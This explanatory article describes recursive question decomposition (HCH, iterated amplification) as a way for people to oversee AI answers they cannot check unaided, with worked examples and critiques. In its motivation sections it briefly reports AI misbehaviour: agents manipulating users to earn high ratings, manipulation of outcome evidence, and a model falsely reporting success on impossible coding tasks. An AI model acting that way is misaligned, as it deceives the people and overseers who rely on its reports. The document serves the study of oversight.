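# Recursive Question Decomposition for Human Oversight of AI

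## Overseeing answers that no one person can check

Recursive question decomposition is a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too long or too hard for any one person to judge. An answerer, which may be a person or an AI model, splits the question into subquestions and gives each to a separate copy of itself. A copy that finds its subquestion still too hard splits it again. Each copy returns its answer to the one that asked, until the first answerer can answer the original question. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can correctly supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Much of the work on it goes back to a short post by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first published in January 2016.

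Developers train a model by scoring what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drove well. Other tasks are "beyond human scale": one person cannot take in enough of a city's transit plan, or of a large computer network's security, to score an AI's work on it. In practice, developers then score an easier proxy that usually tracks what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are. An agent that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers could avoid the proxy by waiting for the real outcome, but data on the long-term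 health of a transit system arrive about ten years late.

Christiano described the same trade-off to Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, using the example of an AI that writes his email. If he scores each email before it is sent, the AI may well know better than he does which emails get replies. If he waits for the reply, he has more evidence. If he waits three years and looks at the state of the friendship, he has more still, but by then the AI has had much more opportunity to manipulate that evidence. For some tasks, neither early nor late judgment is satisfactory. He finds it very hard to say which of two infrastructure bills is better, so he would want AI to help him judge them.

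In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about using AI agents to research whether the next AI is safe. Much of that research consists of "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". When developers train on people's approval of such work, training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues think many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. For example, GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, falsely reported success in 29% of samples. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is more pessimistic about current AI systems, arguing that they already make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing their outputs does not detect.

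People can sometimes trust a very long answer without reading all of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages, which would take about a year of full-time reading at two minutes a page. Mathematicians can trust the result anyway, because a machine checks every small step and people only need to be sure of the statement and the checkers.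 No such checker exists for a transit plan or a safety assessment, so somebody has to judge the steps, and proponents of decomposition hope to make them small enough to judge.

### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano defines a process he named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his definition, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

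Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, asked how the recursion ends, since if Hugh hands every question to the machine, so does every copy of Hugh, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied with a strategy that does end. Hugh answers whatever he can alone, and when a question is too complicated, he splits it and asks the machine about each part. For example, he might see that he could prove a theorem given three lemmas. The copy asked to prove the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and eventually some copy sees that its piece has a short proof and writes it out.

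Christiano offered HCH as the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". The reasoning is clearer in an earlier post of his, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. The answer to any complicated question depends on the answers to many others. How long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each member of the crew, and so on down. Ideally one would learn the right answer to every related question before answering the first. So let $J$ be an oracle that answers any question, and let $R^J(Q)$ be what a person writes down after a few days' work on question $Q$ with $J$ at hand. The oracle reflects that person's considered judgement if

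$$J(Q) = R^J(Q) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

In other words, if the person thought for a few more days with the oracle's help, they would not change any of its answers. Chess shows why this could be far better than unaided judgement. To learn whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks $J$ whether White wins after each one, with Black to play. The person can recognise checkmate without the oracle, and each position's answer follows from the answers for the positions one move later. With some care over draws, $J$ can therefore be right about every position, even though the person never looks more than one move ahead.

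*Epistemology of HCH* compares HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they had all the facts, the time to consider every option and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That proposal sets a goal without saying how to build an AI that achieves it, whereas HCH includes a procedure that a designer can try to approximate as closely as possible.

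Christiano wrote of this model, "It's got plenty of problems, but for now I don't know anything better." Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a version of the same post, calls it "a pretty problematic model". One problem is that the definition may not determine a single set of answers. If questions can lead back to themselves, several different oracles satisfy the definition, and some are bad. In the extreme case, an answer spreads like a virus, leading anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever they are working on. Christiano thought this unlikely, since people can answer some questions directly, but he agreed that a designer would have to rule out bad solutions rather than count on the method to avoid them.

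Christiano was also unsure how much the process could improve the judgement of the person inside it. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgement would still have poor views on political economy. He thought there was a good chance that adults are past some threshold that four-year-olds are not, because adults know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" When a commenter, cousin_it, asked what ten levels of people could do with one day and ten questions each, Christiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass around pointers to larger pieces of work. He added that most people are less optimistic. Ten full levels come to 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years of labour, which makes the guess more plausible than it sounds. Still, cousin_it made a good objection that a day isn't enough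 for anybody to become fluent in calculus, so the guess requires a billion people to use calculus collectively when none of them has had time to learn it.

### What anyone can build

HCH itself is unattainable because it needs unlimited perfect copies of a person, and time has to stop for each copy while the ones below it work. Christiano called it an "inaccessible ideal" and defined some versions that a real learning system could run. For a prediction algorithm $P$, $\text{HCH}^P$ is $P$'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$. For a reinforcement learning algorithm $A$, which learns by maximising a score, $\text{max-HCH}^A$ is the output $A$ gives when the score comes from a human who has consulted $\text{max-HCH}^A$. A third version replaces the algorithm with a prediction market.

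$\text{HCH}^P$ is $P$'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting more of $P$'s predictions, so $P$'s errors can enter at every level. This differs from $P$'s best guess about what the ideal HCH would say, though the two are easy to confuse. Christiano expected $\text{HCH}^P$ to predict less accurately than a direct guess at the ideal would, but to be easier to implement.

No such system can be more capable than the learner inside it. Christiano did not know whether any would match that learner, though he guessed that the reinforcement learning version probably could and the other two probably couldn't. He also did not know whether the systems would continue to reflect the person's judgement. A person who is wary of acting on answers they cannot vouch for gets less out of the system but is more likely to keep it working for their interests. Christiano left open whether such a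 person can have a system that both matches the learner and serves their interests. HCH is the ideal, but people actually build a finite tree in which other people or models stand in for the copies.

### The treasurer and the inquiry report

Suppose an inquiry into a fraud at a charity has produced a 200-page report, and someone asks whether it shows that the treasurer knew of the fraud before the audit. Each copy may either read up to two pages or ask other copies up to ten questions. It then takes 100 copies to read the report, ten more to question those 100, and one to question the ten, for a total of 111.

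The questions form a tree. Each node is a copy together with the question it was given, and its parent is the copy that asked that question. A node that answers without asking further questions is a leaf, and the node with the original question is the root.

The root question is split into ten, one for every twenty pages: does this part of the report contain evidence of when the treasurer learned of the fraud, or of when the audit began, and if so, what? The node for pages 61 to 80 splits the same question among ten leaves, each covering two pages. The leaf for pages 73 and 74 returns the date, substance and page of a memo of 3 March in which the treasurer tells a clerk that certain invoices are false and should be paid anyway. The other nine leaves return no evidence. Their parent combines the ten answers and returns to the root that, according to a memo on page 73, the treasurer knew of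 false invoices on 3 March. The node for pages 141 to 160 returns that the audit began on 10 May.

The root now sees only ten question-answer pairs from the work below. According to two of them, the treasurer knew in March and the audit began in May, so the answer is yes. This is a local check, in which the root judges only that the answer follows if the subanswers are true. Whether they are true depends on work it has not seen.

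A patient reader could get through 200 pages in a day or two, which is convenient, since a person can then compare the tree's answer with the document. The same rules stretch a good deal further, because each added layer multiplies the pages within reach by ten. A document as long as the written Riemann proof would need 30,000 leaves and about 33,000 copies altogether, with five layers below the root. (Reading a proof two pages at a time is, of course, not the same as checking it.)

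### From thought experiment to agents that call themselves

This approach rests on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into many small tasks for workers who each see only a little of the whole. The research non-profit Ought made this hypothesis its main project. Its *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment about which questions a person could still not answer if they had 15 minutes for each and 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate to, and if each copy then had 100 copies of its own.

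Amplification combines a person with many calls to a model to get better answers than either gives alone. The person chooses the subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person composes the final answer. Distillation trains one model to give the answers of this slower process directly. It discards the tree of subquestions, so the model may reach the same answers in a quite different way. Iterated amplification repeats both steps, using the model from each round in the next.

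OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes, for the method to work, that people can break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest pieces themselves. For example, someone might divide the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces might be telling whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

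OpenAI's announcement accompanied a paper in which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei applied the idea from Christiano's posts to machine learning. They tested it on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person, and wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Ought worked on that question. In 2018 it was building software that let people split questions recursively, and in January 2020 it reported on experiments in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews one step at a time. By September 2022 it was publishing a library for programs composed of language-model calls.

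Models now do this kind of splitting themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long text outside the model and lets the model write code that cuts it up and calls further models on the pieces. The system handles inputs more than ten times longer than the model can take in at once. On one test, where the answer depends on comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. More depth did not always help. On questions about large bodies of code, the score rose to 66 at two levels and fell back to 58 at three.

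The design in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) is even closer to Christiano's. The model pauses, opens a fresh context that holds only a subquestion, and gets back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the same arrangement, in which a child call may solve its subproblem or make further calls. Both use the question-answer pair from the inquiry example, with models at every node. But Zhang and colleagues measured the system's ability by scoring final answers against known correct ones, which an overseer does not have.

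That overseer can rely on what the 111 copies report about the treasurer only if four conditions are met. First, the split has to be workable. Splitting by pages fails if the memo on page 73 uses a nickname for the treasurer that only page 12 explains. Second, the subanswers have to justify the conclusion; a dozen suspicious remarks may still not show that the treasurer knew. Third, the tree needs protection against false answers, because a single leaf answer citing a memo that doesn't exist can turn a no at the root into a yes. Fourth, there has to be a practical way to use the result, since few people will pay for 111 copies every time they have a question. A developer would rather have a model that has learned to give the tree's answers without the tree.

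## Setting up the tree and splitting the question

Anyone who sets up a tree has to decide how long each copy may work, how many subquestions it may ask, how many levels there are, what a message may contain, and whether a copy sees the original question. The size of the tree depends on only two of these choices. If every copy above the leaves asks $b$ subquestions and the leaves sit $d$ levels below the root, the number of copies is

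$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1},$$

and $b^d$ of them are leaves. The inquiry example has $b = 10$ and $d = 2$, hence 111 copies, of which 100 are leaves. If each copy has 15 minutes, the tree does nearly 28 hours of work to answer one question about the treasurer.

### What each choice costs

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of posts on factored cognition, commented on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and amount of time that person gets. Developers have a reason to keep the time short, because they can collect many samples of what people do in ten minutes and very few of what people do in ten years. But every copy has to read its question and write its answer. If that takes five minutes, it uses half of a ten-minute turn but very little of a day-long one. Shorter turns also make cousin_it's objection about calculus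 apply to more ideas.

The time limit also caps the number of subquestions, since a parent has to read all the answers. A copy that needs five minutes to think and one minute to read each answer can ask ten questions in 15 minutes. If copies ask fewer, the tree has to be deeper. With two subquestions each, it takes seven levels and 255 copies to get at least 100 leaves. News of a memo then passes through six copies on its way from a leaf to the root, compared with one when each copy asks ten questions. Any of them may drop or garble it. In an early test on EleutherAI's blog, language models made more mistakes on arithmetic problems with deeper nesting, and one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

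Depth costs waiting time as well, and how much depends on whether a copy can write all its questions at once. Suppose a copy works for $t$ minutes in total, its clock stops while it waits, and it asks its questions in $r$ successive rounds, reading one round of answers before it writes the next. It then waits $r$ times for a tree one level shallower, so the root answers after

$$t\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^d)$$

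minutes. For the inquiry that is 45 minutes with one round and an hour and 45 minutes with two. If every copy asks its ten questions one at a time, it is the full 28 hours, and a single person reading straight through would have finished sooner.

A fixed $b$ and $d$ also waste copies on the easy parts. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a catalogue of schemes of this kind, instead gives each copy a budget of calls to divide among its subquestions. In the inquiry, the root has 110 calls to distribute and might assign 11 to each of ten questions, enough for one copy and its ten leaves. If pages 181 to 200 turn out to be blank forms, the copy assigned to them returns its unused calls, and the root can use them where there is more evidence. But a parent has to guess how hard a part is before any copy has looked at it.

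The simplest rule for messages is to allow only plain text. But then no copy can receive more than it has time to read, and Ought points out that the tree can't even sort a list of a million items, because nobody can hand the list to the root. The solution is to allow pointers, which are references to data that a copy can pass on without opening. A copy asked "What is #1 times #2?" can open the two references or leave that to a copy further down. A whole book can pass through the tree this way, with each copy opening a page or so. But a copy that never opens a reference can't notice anything odd in it.

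The last choice is how much to tell a copy about the purpose of its work. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans call a subtask self-contained if people can solve it without the wider context. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, need not know that physics is involved. Self-contained subtasks save reading time, and a stored answer can be reused whenever the same subquestion comes up under a different problem. But a copy that doesn't know the wider context can't tell its parent that the question was the wrong one to ask, or that the page it is reading contains something more important. Ought describes a compromise in which a copy can look up the questions above its own, for instance to find out which unit of measurement its parent would prefer.

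### Notes passed along and calls that make calls

There are other ways to combine many short pieces of work, and the plainest is a chain. Write $H$ for a person with 15 minutes and $f(x, n)$ for a procedure that solves task $x$ with at most $n$ calls to such people. With one person, $f$ is just $H(x)$, and it solves whatever a person can solve in 15 minutes. Ought calls the chain iteration, and for three people it looks like this:

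$$f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, \text{"init"})))$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The first person gets the task, learns that two more people will follow, and starts from an empty note. The next gets the task and the first person's note and has one successor. The last has no successor and writes the answer. Recursion, the arrangement in a tree, has a shorter formula:

$$f(x, n) = H(x, H_{\text{limit } n})$$

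Here a person gets the task and can call on other people, who can call on others in turn, up to $n$ calls in total. Without the limit, this setup is HCH.

Ought's example is 351 × 5019. In a tree, the root can ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, and add the results. In a chain, the first person works out that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700 and leaves a note that 51 × 5019 is still to do. The chain's one real advantage is that everybody sees the whole task and can change the plan, while people in a tree must work with the split the root chose. But a chain passes on only a single note, and each person has to read it, do some work and write the next one within the time limit. A chain is also slow because no one can start before the previous person stops. A chain of 100 people reading the inquiry report two pages at a time takes 25 hours.

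With real people, the two arrangements combine. The formulas assume that answers to subquestions arrive instantly, but people take time, so someone has to decide what the parent does while waiting. If the parent's clock stops, the parent can keep thinking without using up any of the allotted time, which defeats the purpose of the limit. The parent could instead write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but then couldn't reconsider after seeing them. Ought prefers to have one worker handle the question until the first subquestion is asked, a different worker take over when the answer arrives, and so on. The second worker knows the first one's work only from the notes. Each node of the tree therefore becomes a short chain of workers and, like any chain, is vulnerable to bad notes.

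Either arrangement can in principle run any computation, as long as messages can contain pointers. Each person would carry out one step of a program and pass the rest on. So if a tree fails to solve a problem that a computer could solve, the reason is that nobody in the tree has found the right procedure, not that the tree can't run it.

### Copies that can be called back

In the basic scheme, a copy answers once and can't take follow-up questions. Christiano later extended the definition to allow continued conversation and called the result strong HCH. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that people now usually call the original version weak HCH.

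In Ought's description of the mechanism, creating a copy and talking to it are separate steps. When a parent creates a copy, it gets a reference to that copy, say @1. When the parent sends @1 a question, it receives an answer and a new reference, @2, which stands for the same copy after that exchange. The copy will remember the first question if the parent sends a follow-up to @2, but not if the parent sends it to @1. The parent can write to either reference as often as it likes and can pass references to other copies. For example, it can ask one copy about the servers in a network and tell it that another copy, @5, has already studied the routers and can answer questions.

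Real people can't be stored and restarted, so Ought again uses notes in its experiments. Whoever answers a message to @2 reads the earlier worker's notes and tries to continue from there.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compared what the two versions could do under ideal conditions. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), he proved that the weak version can answer every yes-or-no question in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the question and $p$ is a polynomial. His earlier proof covered only problems that need a moderate amount of memory. Researchers had used the same tools to analyse debate between AI systems.

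The proof makes strong assumptions. The person can reliably solve any problem in P, meaning those whose solution time grows no faster than a fixed power of their length, but nothing harder. The person can consult the model at any time. The model can be arbitrarily powerful, and its training has gone perfectly, so it meets the same condition as the oracle $J$ in Christiano's earlier post. Message length is also at most a polynomial in $n$. The weak version "accesses" a class of problems if, for each problem in it, the person has some strategy that makes every such perfectly trained model answer correctly. The person may still be unable to check the answer.

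Any problem in EXP can be solved by a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The person wants to know whether the machine ends by accepting a certain input, and so asks what state it is in at the last step. A copy answers a question about step $i$ by asking about step $i-1$: what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, what was in the cell to the left, and what was in the cell to the right. It then uses the table to work out what happens at step $i$. Copies deal with more distant cells in much the same way, and at step 0 they can answer directly. The machine may run for an exponential number of steps, but the questions stay short because step numbers have few digits. For a trillion steps, 13 digits are enough.

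In strong HCH, the copies can use pointers to refer to a tape of any length. Hubinger's updated list places strong HCH at R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve.

This is a poor forecast of what people could do. If the copies carried out the strategy as a tree, a run of 100 steps would need more than $10^{30}$ of them, most repeating one another's work, though one person could follow the run with a pencil. The proof avoids this problem by assuming a model that already has every answer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that the complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas people run out of time and memory. He can solve any logic puzzle of one notoriously hard type if it has fewer than ten clauses, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that counts as an easy problem. Hubinger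 himself suggested reading the proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how far each scheme might reach.

The theorem also differs from any real case in how questions get split. The machine's table determines every subquestion, so the person in the proof never has to work out how to split a question.

### Initials on page 12

To see how much depends on that, suppose the inquiry report has no memo on page 73. On page 12, a clerk mentions in a memo of 14 January that "R.K." knows the invoices are false. A staff list on page 180 identifies R.K. as the treasurer. The audit still began on 10 May.

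The tree now works as it did the first time. The leaf for pages 11 and 12 looks for evidence of when the treasurer learned of the fraud. It finds a remark about R.K., whom those pages don't identify, and returns no evidence. The leaf for pages 179 and 180 finds a list of names and also returns no evidence. Both are right about their own pages. The copies above them combine the answers correctly, and every local check passes, but the root wrongly concludes that the report does not show that the treasurer knew.

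Cutting the report at different points won't help much when the two pages are 168 pages apart. A designer could give each pair of the report's 100 two-page pieces to its own leaf, but that would take 4,950 leaves, each reading four pages. It would also fail if the evidence were spread across three pieces.

Asking a second round of questions takes far fewer copies. The root starts with a broader question: who, under whatever name the report uses, knew that the invoices were false, when did they know, and when did the audit begin? It hands this to a tree of 111 copies like the earlier one. This time the leaf for page 12 reports the memo, because R.K. is somebody who knew. The root reads the answer, sees that it needs to find out who R.K. is, and sends that question to another 111 copies, which return the staff list. Including the root, the total is 223 copies. In strong HCH, the first 111 copies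 could also answer the second question, because the root could go back to the ones who had read each part and ask whether they had come across an R.K.

Ought describes another variant in which no node ever closes. When an answer changes, the system flags the parent's work as out of date, and someone looks at it again. New information can then spread through the tree without a request from the root. The system needs a rule for choosing which node to show next, because no worker sees more than one.

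The repair was lucky in that whoever wrote the first question realised that people in a report may appear under other names, and the root recognised that an unexplained pair of initials justified using 111 more copies. Any sensible person could make both judgements in a fraud inquiry but might not be able to in an unfamiliar field, and most of the argument about decomposition has been about this difficulty.

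### Whether hard thinking comes apart

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published what he called an uncharitable rant about HCH, which he renamed the Infinite Bureaucracy. He had worked in organisations as they grew, and concluded that they fail because it is hard to find clean ways of dividing a problem that nobody has divided before. A general method for doing this would be worth a great deal of money. Proponents often say that HCH avoids the office politics of a real bureaucracy because the copies all want to help, but in Wentworth's experience most people in bureaucracies want to help too. Someone who doesn't know a field also can't tell a real expert in it from a prestigious fake, and delegating the choice doesn't make this easier, because they can't tell who would be good at choosing.

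The natural answer is to let the tree work out the split, with the root first asking "What approach should we take to this question?" Wentworth asked where that ends. If one copy asks another which questions to ask, and that copy asks a third, one of them must eventually produce a list, and nothing guarantees that the list is complete. Joe Collman replied that the root could instead pass the whole question unaltered to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another as scientists do, and that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Wentworth didn't think that watching such a system would reveal whether it was overlooking something, unless the observer already knew what to look for.

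The inquiry supports Wentworth on this point. Ten reports of "no evidence" look the same whether the treasurer is innocent or just goes by R.K. But Wentworth conceded that the argument applies equally to one person thinking alone, who can't list their own blind spots either. So the argument is a reason to be suspicious of unfamiliar ways of organising thought, but it doesn't show that a hard problem can't be split into smaller ones.

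Shah thought the comparison with bureaucracies was misleading in several ways. Typical employees don't share their organisation's goals, while copies of one model would at least agree with each other. Because every node runs the same model, a developer only has to teach an elaborate way of cooperating once, whereas an organisation has to teach every employee. A tree can also be far larger than any bureaucracy. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, it would represent about $2^{100}$ workers. Wentworth accepted the point about teaching, and said it should then be central to these proposals and people should be testing it. The point about size didn't persuade him because, as far as he can see, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

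Much of this depends on what goes wrong between people who share the same goals. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that standard economic theories attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests, so a group without such conflicts should do much better. Someone else replied with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. Its members trusted each other to be honest, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks with friends. Most of the negotiating stopped when they began charging each person one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that person brought home. Their interests hadn't conflicted, but they hadn't known how much each activity mattered to the others. Dai answered that laborious communication needn't matter to HCH, which has unlimited free labour. That may be true of HCH, but a developer has to pay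 for every call.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, objects to dividing the work into such small pieces. He has been on many teams of about ten people that designed something none of them could have designed alone. They did this by constantly explaining things to each other until everyone understood much of everyone else's part. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which only someone who knew about both would think of. He thinks the project would collapse if a manager replaced the ten people with 100 who each had a tenth of the time. He also compares a person's understanding to a meeting where people sit quietly until something comes up that they know about, whereas a copy in a tree gives its report and takes no further part.

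Strong HCH only partly answers Byrnes. It lets the root call the copy back, but the root has to know it has a reason to. The person at the meeting speaks up without being asked. To do the same, whoever read the staff list on page 180 would have had to know that someone was puzzled about R.K.

Harth told Byrnes not to write the idea off, since a problem isn't necessarily unsolvable. He begins his own argument by suggesting that decomposition is rather natural. Asked for 12 × 17, most people work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Harth believes thinking in general is largely a matter of coming up with subproblems and solving them. If so, the critics can't object that a tree splits problems, because a person thinking alone for a century does so too.

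He then found two differences that count against the tree. The lone thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, while a copy with an hour can do so only a few times. Copies can also communicate only through written messages, so a parent gets the result of 1,000 hours of work without having done the thinking. To show why the first difference matters, Harth supposed that each answer improves a person's understanding by a constant fraction $c$, because people who understand more ask better questions. After $k$ questions, understanding has grown by a factor of $(1+c)^k$. Suppose a copy can ask ten questions, and each answer is good enough to double its understanding. Its understanding grows about a thousandfold. A lone thinker who gains only 10% from each question overtakes it at the 73rd question and can keep going. These numbers are only an illustration, and Harth's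 formula doesn't rest on any data, but it reasonably shows why ten excellent answers may improve understanding less than years of mediocre ones.

Harth came to believe that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, even in the strong version. He gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail to show people who were new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before he wrote the series, he would have said 50% to 60%.

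Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts both the division of labour and the copies themselves, which in practice a developer has to train. He expects that training an AI to do something produces a system that mostly does it "but has a bunch of weird squiggles", and he sees no reason to think a large structure of such systems would behave well. As he understands the disagreement, Christiano expects present methods with much more computing power to produce good enough parts.

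Shah sets a lower bar for splitting questions than Christiano does in his guess about general relativity. He said that, for safety, it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could together match an expert, even if the tree could not do everything a person could do with unlimited time to think. That sounds plausible for an inquiry. It remains an open question when the expert's advantage comes from having absorbed a subject over years, because proponents have not shown how to divide that into fifteen-minute tasks.

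### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tested one version of the question with people early on. From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans ran an experiment in which programmers solved puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that take some mathematical insight and some code, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got a problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player who had not seen any of this work took over, until somebody's program produced the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically. One of the players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for such a problem.

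The experiment had 103 volunteers, who started 40 problems and solved four. They worked a combined 48 hours, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players.

One player later said that the document sometimes ran to ten pages with no obvious next step, and reading it took up the whole turn. The best turns were those where an earlier player had left a clear, separate task. On one problem about prime numbers, someone had noted the need for a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On another problem, 41 people in a row worked on a program with an error in a single line, and none of them found it. A third chain missed the correct answer by about one part in a hundred million.

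Wentworth says these results are just what anyone who had worked in a company would expect. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the problem alone in one turn. He added that this basically matched the official write-up, but the write-up also describes a problem called Prize Strings, on which the players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer.

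The numbers are weak evidence either way. Spread evenly, 48 hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, which is within the range a single programmer would have needed without interruptions. The players can hardly have had time to show what a long relay can do. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, and say "probably" because they didn't run a rigorous comparison. When a reader asked what the project had taught them about the larger question, Goldhaber answered that there wasn't much to conclude, because the problems, the teams or the software might have caused the results.

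Relay also tested the chain rather than the tree. Each player inherited all the earlier work and had a separate subquestion only if a previous player happened to set one up. Goldhaber and Evans say relay is less relevant if isolated subquestions turn out to be important. In Ought's next tool, a web app called Mosaic, people split questions recursively, and each user saw only one node.

Shah had predicted the difficulties before anyone played. He guessed that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, or more than 1,500 turns, and that on an easier one the fifth person might ignore the other four and just solve it. He thinks he would have been much more hopeful if each player had had 30 minutes. He never expected a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without additional tricks, and he doesn't believe Ought did either.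 Ought's researchers had talked from early on about building much larger trees by reusing stored answers or having software do some of the splitting. The relay experiment took 288 turns in total, while Ought's thought experiment allows 10,101 for a single question.

Shah adds that Ought picked tasks on which success would have helped make a case for safety, but failure would not have refuted factored cognition. That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but it means that four solved problems out of 40 are weak evidence against the idea, and that the idea remains about as untested as it was before the experiment.

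Harth was more hopeful about cases in which someone already has an answer and only needs to convince others of it, because the person splitting the question then knows what answer the pieces must lead to. For example, he broke a short linear algebra proof into seven claims. One is that $\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = (\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}$, which anybody who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what the proof is about. The last is that the other six together prove the theorem, and a reader has to learn what the theorem means to check that one.

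## Making subanswers justify the answer

Harth's seventh claim, that the other six together prove the theorem, is the kind of judgement every parent in a tree has to make. A parent sees only the question-answer pairs, so they must contain whatever convinces it.

### A bare yes and a dated memo

Suppose the root in the inquiry had asked each of its ten copies whether its twenty pages show that the treasurer knew of the fraud before the audit. The copy for pages 61 to 80 answers yes and the other nine answer no. The root's answer follows logically, since if those pages show that the treasurer knew, so does the report. But this step is easy to check only because all the difficult reasoning is left to the copy that answered yes. That copy couldn't settle the question, because the date of the audit is somewhere in pages 141 to 160, which it never had. It may have assumed that the audit came later.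 The root can't tell, because it would have received the same yes from a copy that had found a signed confession.

In the original tree, the root instead asked each copy for any evidence of when the treasurer learned of the fraud or when the audit began, and it got back ten answers:

| Pages | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | No evidence. |
| 21–40 | No evidence. |
| 41–60 | No evidence. |
| 61–80 | Yes. According to a memo on page 73, the treasurer knew of false invoices on 3 March. |
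| 81–100 | No evidence. |
| 101–120 | No evidence. |
| 121–140 | No evidence. |
| 141–160 | Yes. The audit began on 10 May. |
| 161–180 | No evidence. |
| 181–200 | No evidence. |

The root can work out the answer for itself from these pairs by comparing two dates. It can also see that neither date has a year. If the memo is from the March after the audit, the answer may be no, so a careful root would ask one more question to check. The root also has to supply the premise that a treasurer who knew the invoices were false knew of the fraud.

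### From the leaves to the root

A parent's local check is sound if it never accepts a false answer when all the subanswers are true. In a finite tree, if every leaf answer is true and every node above the leaves passes a sound local check, the root answer is true.

The proof is by induction from the leaves. Define the height of a node as the number of steps down to the furthest leaf below it, so that leaves have height 0. Their answers are true by assumption. Now take a node of height $h$, and suppose that every answer at a lower height is true. All the node's children are at lower heights, so their answers are true. The node passed its check and the check is sound, so its own answer is true as well. The root of a finite tree has a finite height, so the argument eventually reaches it. In the inquiry it takes two steps, from the 100 leaves to the ten copies above them and from those ten to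 the root. (If the questions went round in a circle, the argument would have no leaves to start from.)

The proof is easy, but its conditions are hard to meet. Of the 100 leaves, 98 return "no evidence", which is true only if the copy read both its pages and missed nothing. If each of the 111 copies independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that none of them errs is only about 33%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each copy to err only about once in 2,200 questions. These figures are pessimistic because a mistake about an irrelevant page does no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies after a single mistake.

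Soundness is also harder to achieve than it looks. The tree that missed "R.K." doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the root's check was unsound. It accepted the step from "no two pages contain evidence by themselves" to "the report contains no evidence", which doesn't follow. A sound judge would have rejected that step. But a judge who rejects every step is also sound, and the tree then produces no answers.

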